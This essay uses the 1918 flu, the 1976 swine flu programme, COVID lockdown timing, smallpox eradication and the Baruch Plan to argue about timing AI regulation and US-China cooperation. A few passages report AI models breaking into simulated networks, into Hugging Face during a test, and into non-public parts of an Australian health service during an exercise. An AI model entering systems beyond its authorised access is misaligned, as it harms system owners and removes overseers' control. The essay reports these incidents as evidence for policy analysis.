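If infections double every three days, officials who wait a week to act face about five times as many, and those who wait two weeks face about 25 times as many. Officials who wait for deaths to rise will underestimate how far the disease has already spread. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, people typically died about ten days after catching the virus, and infections that double every three days grow tenfold in that time.

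No epidemic grows this fast for long, because people become immune or start to avoid one another. The formula describes the first weeks of an outbreak, not its final death toll. Researchers who study 1918 agree fairly well about how early action affected the worst weeks but disagree about its effect on total deaths.

### American cities in 1918

The pandemic killed between 550,000 and 675,000 Americans, and doctors had no effective vaccine or treatment. Its deadliest wave reached Boston in late August 1918 and spread generally from east to west. Each city chose its own response. Most closed schools and banned public gatherings, and some also isolated the sick and quarantined their contacts. Few closed ordinary businesses, though many staggered opening hours to reduce crowding on trams.

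*Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, by Markel, Lipman and colleagues, compared 43 cities over 24 weeks. It counted each city's response time from the day its weekly death rate from influenza and pneumonia passed twice the usual level to the day it introduced its first measure. The response time is negative if the city acted before its death rate passed that level.

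| City | Response time (days) | Peak weekly excess deaths per 100,000 | Total excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | −11 | 90 | 452 |
| St Louis | 1 | 30 | 358 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 | 131 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 | 250 | 748 |
| Grand Rapids | 17 | 15 | 211 |

St Louis closed its schools and banned gatherings almost at once, and kept both measures for about ten weeks. Pittsburgh banned gatherings on 4 October but left its schools open until 24 October, and the state lifted the ban on gatherings nine days later. Pittsburgh had the highest total of the 43 cities. Grand Rapids, Michigan, acted late and had the lowest, so speed alone does not explain the differences between cities.

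Speed did matter on average. In the 21 cities that responded fastest, the median peak was 68 deaths per 100,000 a week, 46 per cent lower than the 126 in the 21 slowest. The median total was 451 deaths per 100,000, 22 per cent lower than the slowest cities' 580.

Two other teams found much the same. Richard Hatchett and colleagues studied 19 kinds of measure in 17 cities, and CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) reports that peak death rates were about 50 per cent lower where officials acted early. Their abstract, quoted in the Healthcare Economist blog post *public health interventions during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007), gives a drop of about 20 per cent in total deaths, with weaker statistical support. Martin Bootsma and Neil Ferguson fitted a mathematical model to 16 cities and estimated that the most successful ones cut total deaths by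 10 to 30 per cent.

In cities that had two waves, deaths typically fell after the city imposed measures and rose again after it lifted them. Markel and colleagues found no city where deaths reached a second peak while the first set of measures was still in force. This is useful further evidence because comparing a city with itself removes many of the differences between cities such as Denver and Boston.

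The records have gaps. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, Barry (2007) disputes how Markel's team described those two cities and doubts that New York ever seriously enforced the quarantine it announced. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that nobody knows what people did, and that orders may have worked mainly by frightening them into staying at home. Hatchett replied that whether the orders worked matters more than how. That is a fair answer for a mayor deciding whether to issue an order, but it helps less in deciding how strict the order needs to be.

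### Fewer deaths, or later ones?

The economist Robert Barro raised a more serious objection during the first months of COVID-19. City officials often acted because deaths were rising, which makes it hard to tell what their measures achieved. Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, tried to address this problem by using each city's distance from Boston. Cities further away had more warning and kept measures for longer, and he assumed that distance affected deaths only in this way. He found that more measures clearly reduced deaths in the peak week relative to the average week, but their effect on total deaths was small and could have been due to chance.

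Barro's numbers leave open whether the measures saved lives, although people often take his result to mean that they saved nobody. He estimates that a city with about 47 more days of measures than average, adding the different types together, had a total death rate about 8 per cent lower. The usual margin of error runs from a 23 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise, a range that includes the 20 per cent reduction Hatchett's team found.

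Barro suggests two explanations for the weak result. Cities may have lifted their measures too soon, since school closures and bans on gatherings each lasted only 36 days on average. Or the measures may have postponed deaths without preventing them.

A standard model of epidemics shows how both could be partly true. Suppose each infected person would infect two others if nobody were immune. New infections start to fall once half the population has caught the disease, but so many people are infectious by then that the epidemic carries on well past that point. The share who eventually catch it, *z*, satisfies

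$$z=1-e^{-2z}$$

which gives about 80 per cent. Measures that slow the spread around the peak can bring the total down towards 50 per cent, a reduction of just over a third. A city can do better only if it keeps the virus out or keeps its measures going until a vaccine or treatment arrives. Australia kept the virus out until early 1919 with a strict quarantine of ships. Barro notes that it eventually lost 0.3 per cent of its people, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent in the 48 countries he had studied.

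Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found larger effects than Barro by looking for cities that acted both quickly and strictly. Across 46 cities, that combination cut peak deaths by about half and total deaths by 24 to 34 per cent. The results held up when they controlled for longitude and the date the flu arrived. These controls matter because the virus may have weakened as it moved west, which would make the measures taken by western cities, which had time to prepare, look more effective than they were.

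Evidence from smaller cities is similar for peak deaths but less certain for total deaths. In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price used digitised death certificates to compare four cities in Ohio and Massachusetts that took no measures that autumn, each with a weighted mixture of similar cities that did. Peak deaths were between 19 and 126 per cent higher in the four cities. In two of the comparisons, though, the measures only delayed some of the deaths. Chapelle (2020), in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, argues that intensive measures may have raised deaths in the following years by leaving more people without immunity.

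There is strong evidence that early measures lowered the peak, and reasonably good evidence that they lowered the total by about a fifth. They also seem to have disrupted business less than their opponents feared. Correia and colleagues found that disruption rose by similar amounts in strict and lenient cities, because frightened customers and sick workers stayed at home in both. They warn against applying this finding to COVID-19, which was less deadly to people of working age and led governments to impose much wider closures.

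In October 1918 the health commissioner of Omaha banned gatherings before the city had a serious outbreak. He said he would "rather be blamed for being over cautious" than be responsible for a death. In 1976 American officials reasoned the same way, with a very different result.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit died of influenza at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Laboratory tests showed that he and several others had a swine virus similar to the 1918 pandemic virus. The camp had 13 confirmed cases, and blood tests suggested that several hundred recruits had caught the virus, so it could spread between people. Investigators looked elsewhere and found no other outbreak.

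The comparison with 1918 shaped what followed. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies to the virus, and many specialists believed that pandemics occurred about once a decade and that another was nearly due. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decisions for the health secretary who inherited the programme. Neustadt was later one of the two Harvard teachers who recommended listing the differences between a past case and a present one. Here the differences were considerable, since antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many victims in 1918, and a virus of this type had been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s.

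On 10 March the government's vaccine advisers met in Atlanta. Most of them privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not tell one another or the politicians, because they considered such numbers unscientific. One member, Reuel Stallones, later described their logic as a table with four boxes, based on whether a pandemic came and whether the government vaccinated. In this table, the only avoidable harm came from a pandemic without vaccination. The table showed no downside to vaccinating people when no pandemic came.

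David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended vaccinating the whole population. He had a deadline because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise more. President Ford announced the programme that month, after meeting the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. Congress provided about \$135 million.

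Trials then showed that one dose did not protect children. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government took on the risk of lawsuits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) suggests that this demand convinced many people that something was wrong with the vaccine. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks, a record for influenza vaccination.

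By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. That is about 12 for every million people vaccinated, though some would have developed the syndrome anyway. The pandemic never came, and the next health secretary dismissed Sencer.

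### Deciding in stages

A rough calculation suggests that vaccinating everyone could be better than doing nothing, even if the programme looks foolish in hindsight. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, so vaccinating some 200 million Americans would have killed about 100. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed at least 70,000 Americans, so even a 2 per cent chance of a repeat meant at least 1,400 expected deaths. A vaccine that prevented half of those would have reduced expected deaths by at least 700, compared with the 100 or so caused by the side effect.

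Officials had a third choice, which was to make the vaccine and store it. Russell Alexander, another of the advisers, raised this in March, so mildly that some colleagues barely remembered it. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg explain how the government could have separated the two decisions:

1. Order the vaccine at once, because the egg supply could not wait.
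2. Announce publicly what would start mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.
3. Write down the assumptions behind the plan, and ask which evidence would change it and to what.

The third step would have helped most. Ford had told the public in March that everyone needed the vaccine. By summer the virus had not reappeared, but his advisers still said a pandemic was possible, and he had no agreed reason to stop. If they had stated their odds in March, he could have asked in July whether the odds had fallen.

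Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme together, answer that an epidemic would have spread faster than anyone could vaccinate. The arithmetic partly supports them. Sceptical state officials said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak, but if infections doubled every three days, ten would become ten million in that time. National epidemics usually spread more slowly, though. In 1957 the new virus caused its first American outbreaks in June and did not peak until October. A stockpile would have come too late for the first towns but in time for many others, and measures like the closures of 1918 could have given some of them extra weeks. Closures and a stockpile work best together, because closures slow the spread while people receive the stored vaccine.

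The false alarm also damaged the CDC's reputation. Neustadt and Fineberg thought that people would be more suspicious of its next warning, and that people could die as a result if the warning was right. Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. With a staged plan, they could have reacted just as early while committing to less.

### Britain in March 2020

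The UK was slow to act against COVID-19, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by the former judge Heather Hallett. In its November 2025 findings on political decision-making, the inquiry described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". On 16 March ministers advised people to avoid unnecessary contact. They ordered a lockdown on 23 March, the day their scientific advisers estimated that the number of patients in intensive care was doubling every three to four days.

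According to the Inquiry, modelling shows that locking down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48 per cent. It also found that earlier and milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Ministers repeated the mistake in the autumn, when they rejected their advisers' call for a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in September and ordered a longer one for England in November.

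The figure of 23,000 matches the result of a 2021 study by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, which had an uncertainty range of about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. A 48 per cent reduction is much less than the 80 per cent that a fivefold difference in infections would imply. It is roughly what one would expect if infections doubled only once that week, which makes sense if many people had already changed their behaviour.

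Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, went further. Working backwards from the dates of deaths, he concluded in a 2021 paper in *Biometrics* that infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown began. If so, the compulsory order had less effect than it has in the model, and voluntary changes had more. This is a good reason to doubt that the figure of 23,000 measures the effect of a legal order. It is a weaker defence of the delay, because people could have made the voluntary changes a week earlier if the government had asked.

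Another objection, also raised about 1918, is that the model stops in July, and an earlier lockdown might have delayed some deaths until the next wave. But treatment had improved by then. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and vaccination began that December. People who avoided infection in March 2020 therefore had a better chance of surviving if they caught the virus later, which was much less true in 1918.

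### How far AI moves in eighteen months

AI progress has a doubling time too. METR, an evaluation group, gives AI models software tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated a doubling time of about eight months for cyber tasks alone.

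Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, the draft bill in Congress, would take effect 18 months after it passed. The table shows how much task length would grow in that time if each trend continued. The last column adds eight months for Congress to pass the bill, which is how long it took to pass the 1938 drug law after the elixir deaths.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 26 months |
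|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software since 2023 | 4.3 months | 18-fold | 66-fold |
| METR, software since 2019 | 7 months | 6-fold | 13-fold |
| UK institute, cyber tasks | 8 months | 5-fold | 10-fold |

If the best model could do a day's work when the bill passed, then on the fastest trend its successors could do nearly a month's work by the time the rules applied. Legislators would have written the rules with much less capable models in mind.

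These figures are for tasks that a model completes half the time, which is not yet reliable enough for most jobs. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, and few are long enough to test the latest models, so its estimates for those models are very uncertain. A model that can handle tasks 18 times as long is not 18 times as harmful. Some dangerous abilities may appear suddenly, when a model becomes able to complete the last step of an attack, and others may never do so.

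The UK institute's tests of complete attacks show such a jump. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts. The institute also tested models on a much harder network, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but by 1 December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had got through in every run they completed, doing original security research on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was \$168.

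The two networks are different tests, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Both were also easier to break into than a real company's defended network. But less than eight months passed between the first success on the easy network and consistent success on the hard one. If Congress had passed a law in April that took effect 18 months later, the law would still have been ten months from taking effect at the end of that period.

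### Can institutions keep pace?

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect a much larger acceleration. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They reason that scientific progress depends on how much thinking goes into it, and that the amount AI supplies is growing hundreds of times faster than the amount people supply. Once AI can do most research tasks, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

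Human institutions would not speed up to match the pace of research. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945. At ten times the speed, a government would have had about eight months after the discovery to decide what to do with the weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare now, because there may be no time to deliberate later.

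The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and putting those products to use. The last step is slow. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and courts are even slower to adopt anything that could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. They want governments to make society more resilient and are wary of drastic restrictions based on speculative risks.

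Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Mathematics has moved at something like the speed MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, partly because computers can check proofs, but laboratory science has not. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

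AI also still falls short in ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Cybersecurity is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because attackers can use AI without waiting for a hospital or a bank to adopt it. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws by mid-November, a rise that the security firm VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent, so the number they exploit also roughly doubled.

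Defenders have adapted unevenly. A rich company can use AI to keep up with the flaws that AI finds. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). But much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and smaller projects cannot work at that rate. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI had 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

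Slow adoption protects society only from harms that come through adoption, such as mass unemployment or bad medical advice, and not from a criminal who uses a model the week it comes out or an accident inside the company that built it. OpenAI's models, one of them still unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during a test. To guard against such dangers, institutions have to keep pace with capability, and legislatures have not. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Smaller bodies can move faster. Britain set up its testing institute within months in 2023, and the institute measured the jump in models' hacking ability as it happened.

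### How early to set a trigger

Neustadt and Fineberg's advice for swine flu suits this problem. A government can prepare at once by hiring testers, passing the legal powers it might need and requiring companies to report accidents, but delay the most burdensome restrictions until measurements show a warning sign. AI companies' capability thresholds are an attempt to define such a sign, but a threshold set at the dangerous level would trigger a response too late, because safeguards take time to put in place.

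If safeguards take *L* months to start and the measured ability doubles every *d* months, the trigger has to be at or below a fraction

$$2^{-L/d}$$

of the dangerous level. Suppose officials decided that a model would be too dangerous to leave unrestricted once it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 200 hours (an invented figure), and that ability doubled every 4.3 months. With an 18-month start, they would have to act when models reached 11 hours. With a six-month start, they could wait until 76 hours.

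An early trigger will cause more false alarms, and a false alarm as expensive as the swine flu programme could discredit the next warning. Officials can limit that damage by starting with steps that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing or restricted access. They can also shorten the delay before safeguards start. If the inspectors and legal powers were ready and safeguards could start within a month, the trigger could be set at 170 hours, by which time officials would know much more about whether the danger was real.

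## Cooperation between rival states

A government can't stop a virus, a weapon or an AI model that another country releases, however early it acts at home. The United States and the Soviet Union faced two such dangers, nuclear weapons and smallpox. They failed to agree on control of atomic energy in 1946, a year after fighting as allies, but they helped to eradicate smallpox in the 1960s and 1970s while aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

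### Soviet vaccine and American money

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from Asia. WHO's members endorsed the idea in 1959 but gave it very little money, because WHO and the United States were already committed to a campaign against malaria.

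President Lyndon Johnson backed smallpox eradication in 1965, and the United States then paid for vaccination in about 20 countries of West and Central Africa. In 1966 WHO's members approved a special budget of \$2.4 million a year, by a margin of two votes. The intensified programme began in January 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. It relied heavily on vaccine from the Soviet Union, which donated more than a billion doses in all.

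The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to gain from eradicating smallpox. As long as the disease survived anywhere, they had to keep vaccinating their own people, which was expensive and occasionally fatal. The vaccine killed nine Americans in 1968, when no American caught smallpox.

### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

The original plan was mass vaccination. If each smallpox case infects *R* other people in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once the immune share of the population exceeds

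$$1-\frac{1}{R}$$

With *R* at about 5, smallpox should stop spreading once 80 per cent of people are immune. But in crowded parts of Asia, it kept spreading even where more than 80 per cent had vaccination scars, because the people whom vaccinators had missed often lived close together.

In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough smallpox vaccine for the whole region. He asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then sent his teams to vaccinate the people around each one. The disease disappeared from the area within months, although about half the population remained unvaccinated.

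The formula helps to explain why. If a team prevents a share *f* of the infections that each case would have caused, the average case infects *R*(1 − *f*) others. The outbreak shrinks when *f* is above the same 80 per cent, but the team has to reach only a few hundred people around each patient rather than four-fifths of a country. If it prevents 90 per cent, each case leads to half a case on average. After seven rounds of infection, or about four months, a hundred cases would fall to fewer than one.

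This depended on the biology of smallpox. Almost everyone who could pass on the virus had an obvious rash, so villagers could recognise it from a photograph. The virus usually took about twelve days to make someone ill, and vaccination in the first few days after exposure could still protect them. No animal carried the virus, so it could not return once people stopped infecting one another. The freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent for a month in tropical heat, and one dose protected people for years. A new forked needle used a quarter as much vaccine, and people could learn to use it in minutes.

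Eradicating smallpox also took a huge effort. India sent more than 100,000 workers to search for cases, and they visited about 100 million homes in little more than a week. The country recorded about 188,000 cases in 1974 and its last in May 1975. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980, after two more years of searching.

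The intensified programme cost about \$300 million, and the affected countries paid roughly two-thirds of it. If smallpox had gone on killing 2 million people a year, as it did in 1967, it would have killed almost 100 million more by 2026. Few public programmes have saved so many lives for so little money, though the number of deaths averted is uncertain because ordinary vaccination would have reduced the toll and population growth would have raised it.

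### Force in the last villages

The historian Paul Greenough documented how foreign epidemiologists and local staff in India and Bangladesh sometimes vaccinated people against smallpox by force between 1973 and 1975 (*Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign*, 1995). Teams broke down doors at night, chased people who ran, and pulled women and children out of hiding places. Some villagers fought back. Greenough warned that such methods leave resentment that can make the next vaccination campaign harder.

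His evidence does not show how much of the success depended on force. Most people accepted the vaccine, and the programme had managed without raids in many other countries. But the method required vaccinating nearly everyone around a case, so a few refusals in an infected village put far more pressure on vaccinators than the same number would have in a mass campaign. India still had elections and a free press during the campaign, but they did not prevent the abuse. Indira Gandhi's government began to censor newspapers a month after the country's last smallpox case.

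### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick [living] and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and Baruch was offering to give them up.

Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan was based on a report that Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal had overseen that spring, with Robert Oppenheimer as the leading scientist. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that the report's central idea was international ownership, because inspection alone would not be enough. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still operate power stations, with fuel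 from the authority. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no single state would be left with all of them.

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Baruch made it tougher on violators and easier on business:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
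- No permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto that punishment.
- Private companies could keep mining and refining uranium, under licence or inspection.
- The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs at the end.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

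The Soviet objections to Baruch's plan had substance as well as propaganda value. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, both of which the Americans knew little about. The plan required it to reveal both before the United States gave up anything important. The Americans and their allies also dominated the UN, so Moscow expected them to control the new authority.

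Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten it with war whether or not it had a veto.

The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually told people that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 10,000 warheads.

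### Broad support, weakly held

Zaidi and Dafoe find that the plan's support was impressively wide, considering how radical it was. Atomic scientists campaigned for international control, much of the public liked the idea, and it became official American policy. But many of the powerful people who backed it had other motives or changed their minds:

- Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee behind the original report partly to keep atomic policy inside his department.
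- Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946, as he came to see Soviet foreign policy as aggressive.
- Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades.
- By 1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks.

Soviet support was weaker still. After Hiroshima, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Better diplomacy therefore probably would not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it could have succeeded only in a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They had much less Soviet material than American, but the Soviet material they had supports the same conclusion.

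Even with goodwill on both sides, inspectors who could see enough of the Soviet Union to reassure Washington would also have found the sites that American bombers would need to hit. Moscow had reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

### When a rival keeps its word

A simple calculation shows why rivals could cooperate over smallpox and not over the bomb. Suppose a state would gain *G* by secretly breaking an agreement and getting away with it, and would lose *L* if others caught it. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, keeping the agreement pays only when

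$$p>\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a state would gain as much from cheating as it would lose by getting caught, other states need more than a 50 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need more than a 90 per cent chance. No country gained anything by keeping smallpox among its own people, so the gain from cheating was close to zero and WHO needed few powers of inspection. A government might hide an outbreak to avoid embarrassment, as Somalia did in 1976, but it could not hide the rash for long. The gain from cheating on the atomic bomb was enormous, and Stalin would not accept the inspections that could have raised the chance of catching it.

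Eradication also threatened nobody powerful. By contrast, if the Baruch Plan had worked, it would have taken the atomic bomb, the most valuable new weapon, from the American armed forces and opened the Soviet Union, a closed dictatorship, to foreign inspectors.

Cooperation on smallpox had one exception, which was the use of the virus as a weapon. The virus became more useful as a weapon against a country as that country vaccinated fewer people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union went on producing smallpox for military use after eradication. A 1972 treaty banned such weapons but provided for no routine inspections. So the government that had proposed eradicating smallpox broke its word where cheating gave it an advantage and other states could not check.

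### Where AI fits

AI resembles smallpox in some ways and the bomb in others, so one judgement for the whole technology would be misleading.

| Condition | Smallpox | Atomic energy, 1946 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rival gain by cheating? | Hardly at all | Enormously | Enormously from more capable models, but little from letting terrorists use them |
| Can others check? | Yes, by looking for cases | Only with inspections that Stalin refused | Large data centres partly, training and copied models much less |
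| Does success hurt anyone powerful? | No | Both governments | Limits on training would hurt developers and investors, while shared safety tests would cost them little |

A limit on how capable models may become looks most like the Baruch Plan. It may be even harder to achieve, because a country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

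Agreements to share safety methods, warn of accidents or keep models away from people who want to make biological weapons are more like the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The United States and China would both suffer if either lost control of a powerful system. Their interests still do not match perfectly, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

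In *Going Nuclear?* (2023), Backovsky and Bryson argue that AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. They admire its combination of technical skill and political independence. In 2003 the agency's director contradicted American claims by telling the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Backovsky and Bryson also answer the objection that AI is only software by pointing out that computing needs buildings, energy and chips.

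This is a good argument for an independent agency with its own experts, but the IAEA has an easier job than an AI agency would. It mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them, and it does not inspect the largest arsenals. The most capable AI models are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with the two countries best able to refuse it. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) uses the same history to suggest that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. That seems right for the near future, though partial measures did not prevent the nuclear arms race.

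### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with partial measures. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington and, according to China's account, told Trump that the two sides could work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

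ABC News reported that China and the United States ended the summit by agreeing to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said that a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

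As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for that meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also found no public information on who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither topic.

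These gaps matter because a rival could mistake an accident for an attack, as Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Australia is an American ally. If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

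### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and he wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four aims:

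- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four would by itself limit how capable a model may become, so the Compact avoids the hardest problem that Baruch faced. Reporting incidents and keeping AI from criminals are the easiest parts, since every government benefits. Independent checks are harder because an outside expert who learns enough to judge a Chinese model's safety may also learn how its developer built it, much as an inspector in 1946 might have learned which sites to attack.

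Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has opened the institute's expertise to other countries. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that the plan needs both the United States and China. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek report on Politico's coverage, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises at home, such as the White House Accord.

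Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could prevent a clash of rules, but it delays safety measures in Britain until other governments agree, which they may never do. The Soviet Union eliminated smallpox at home before there was a global plan, and its success made Zhdanov's proposal more credible. For eight years, the global smallpox campaign was a resolution with little funding, and the same could easily happen to the Compact.

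### Does it take a crisis?

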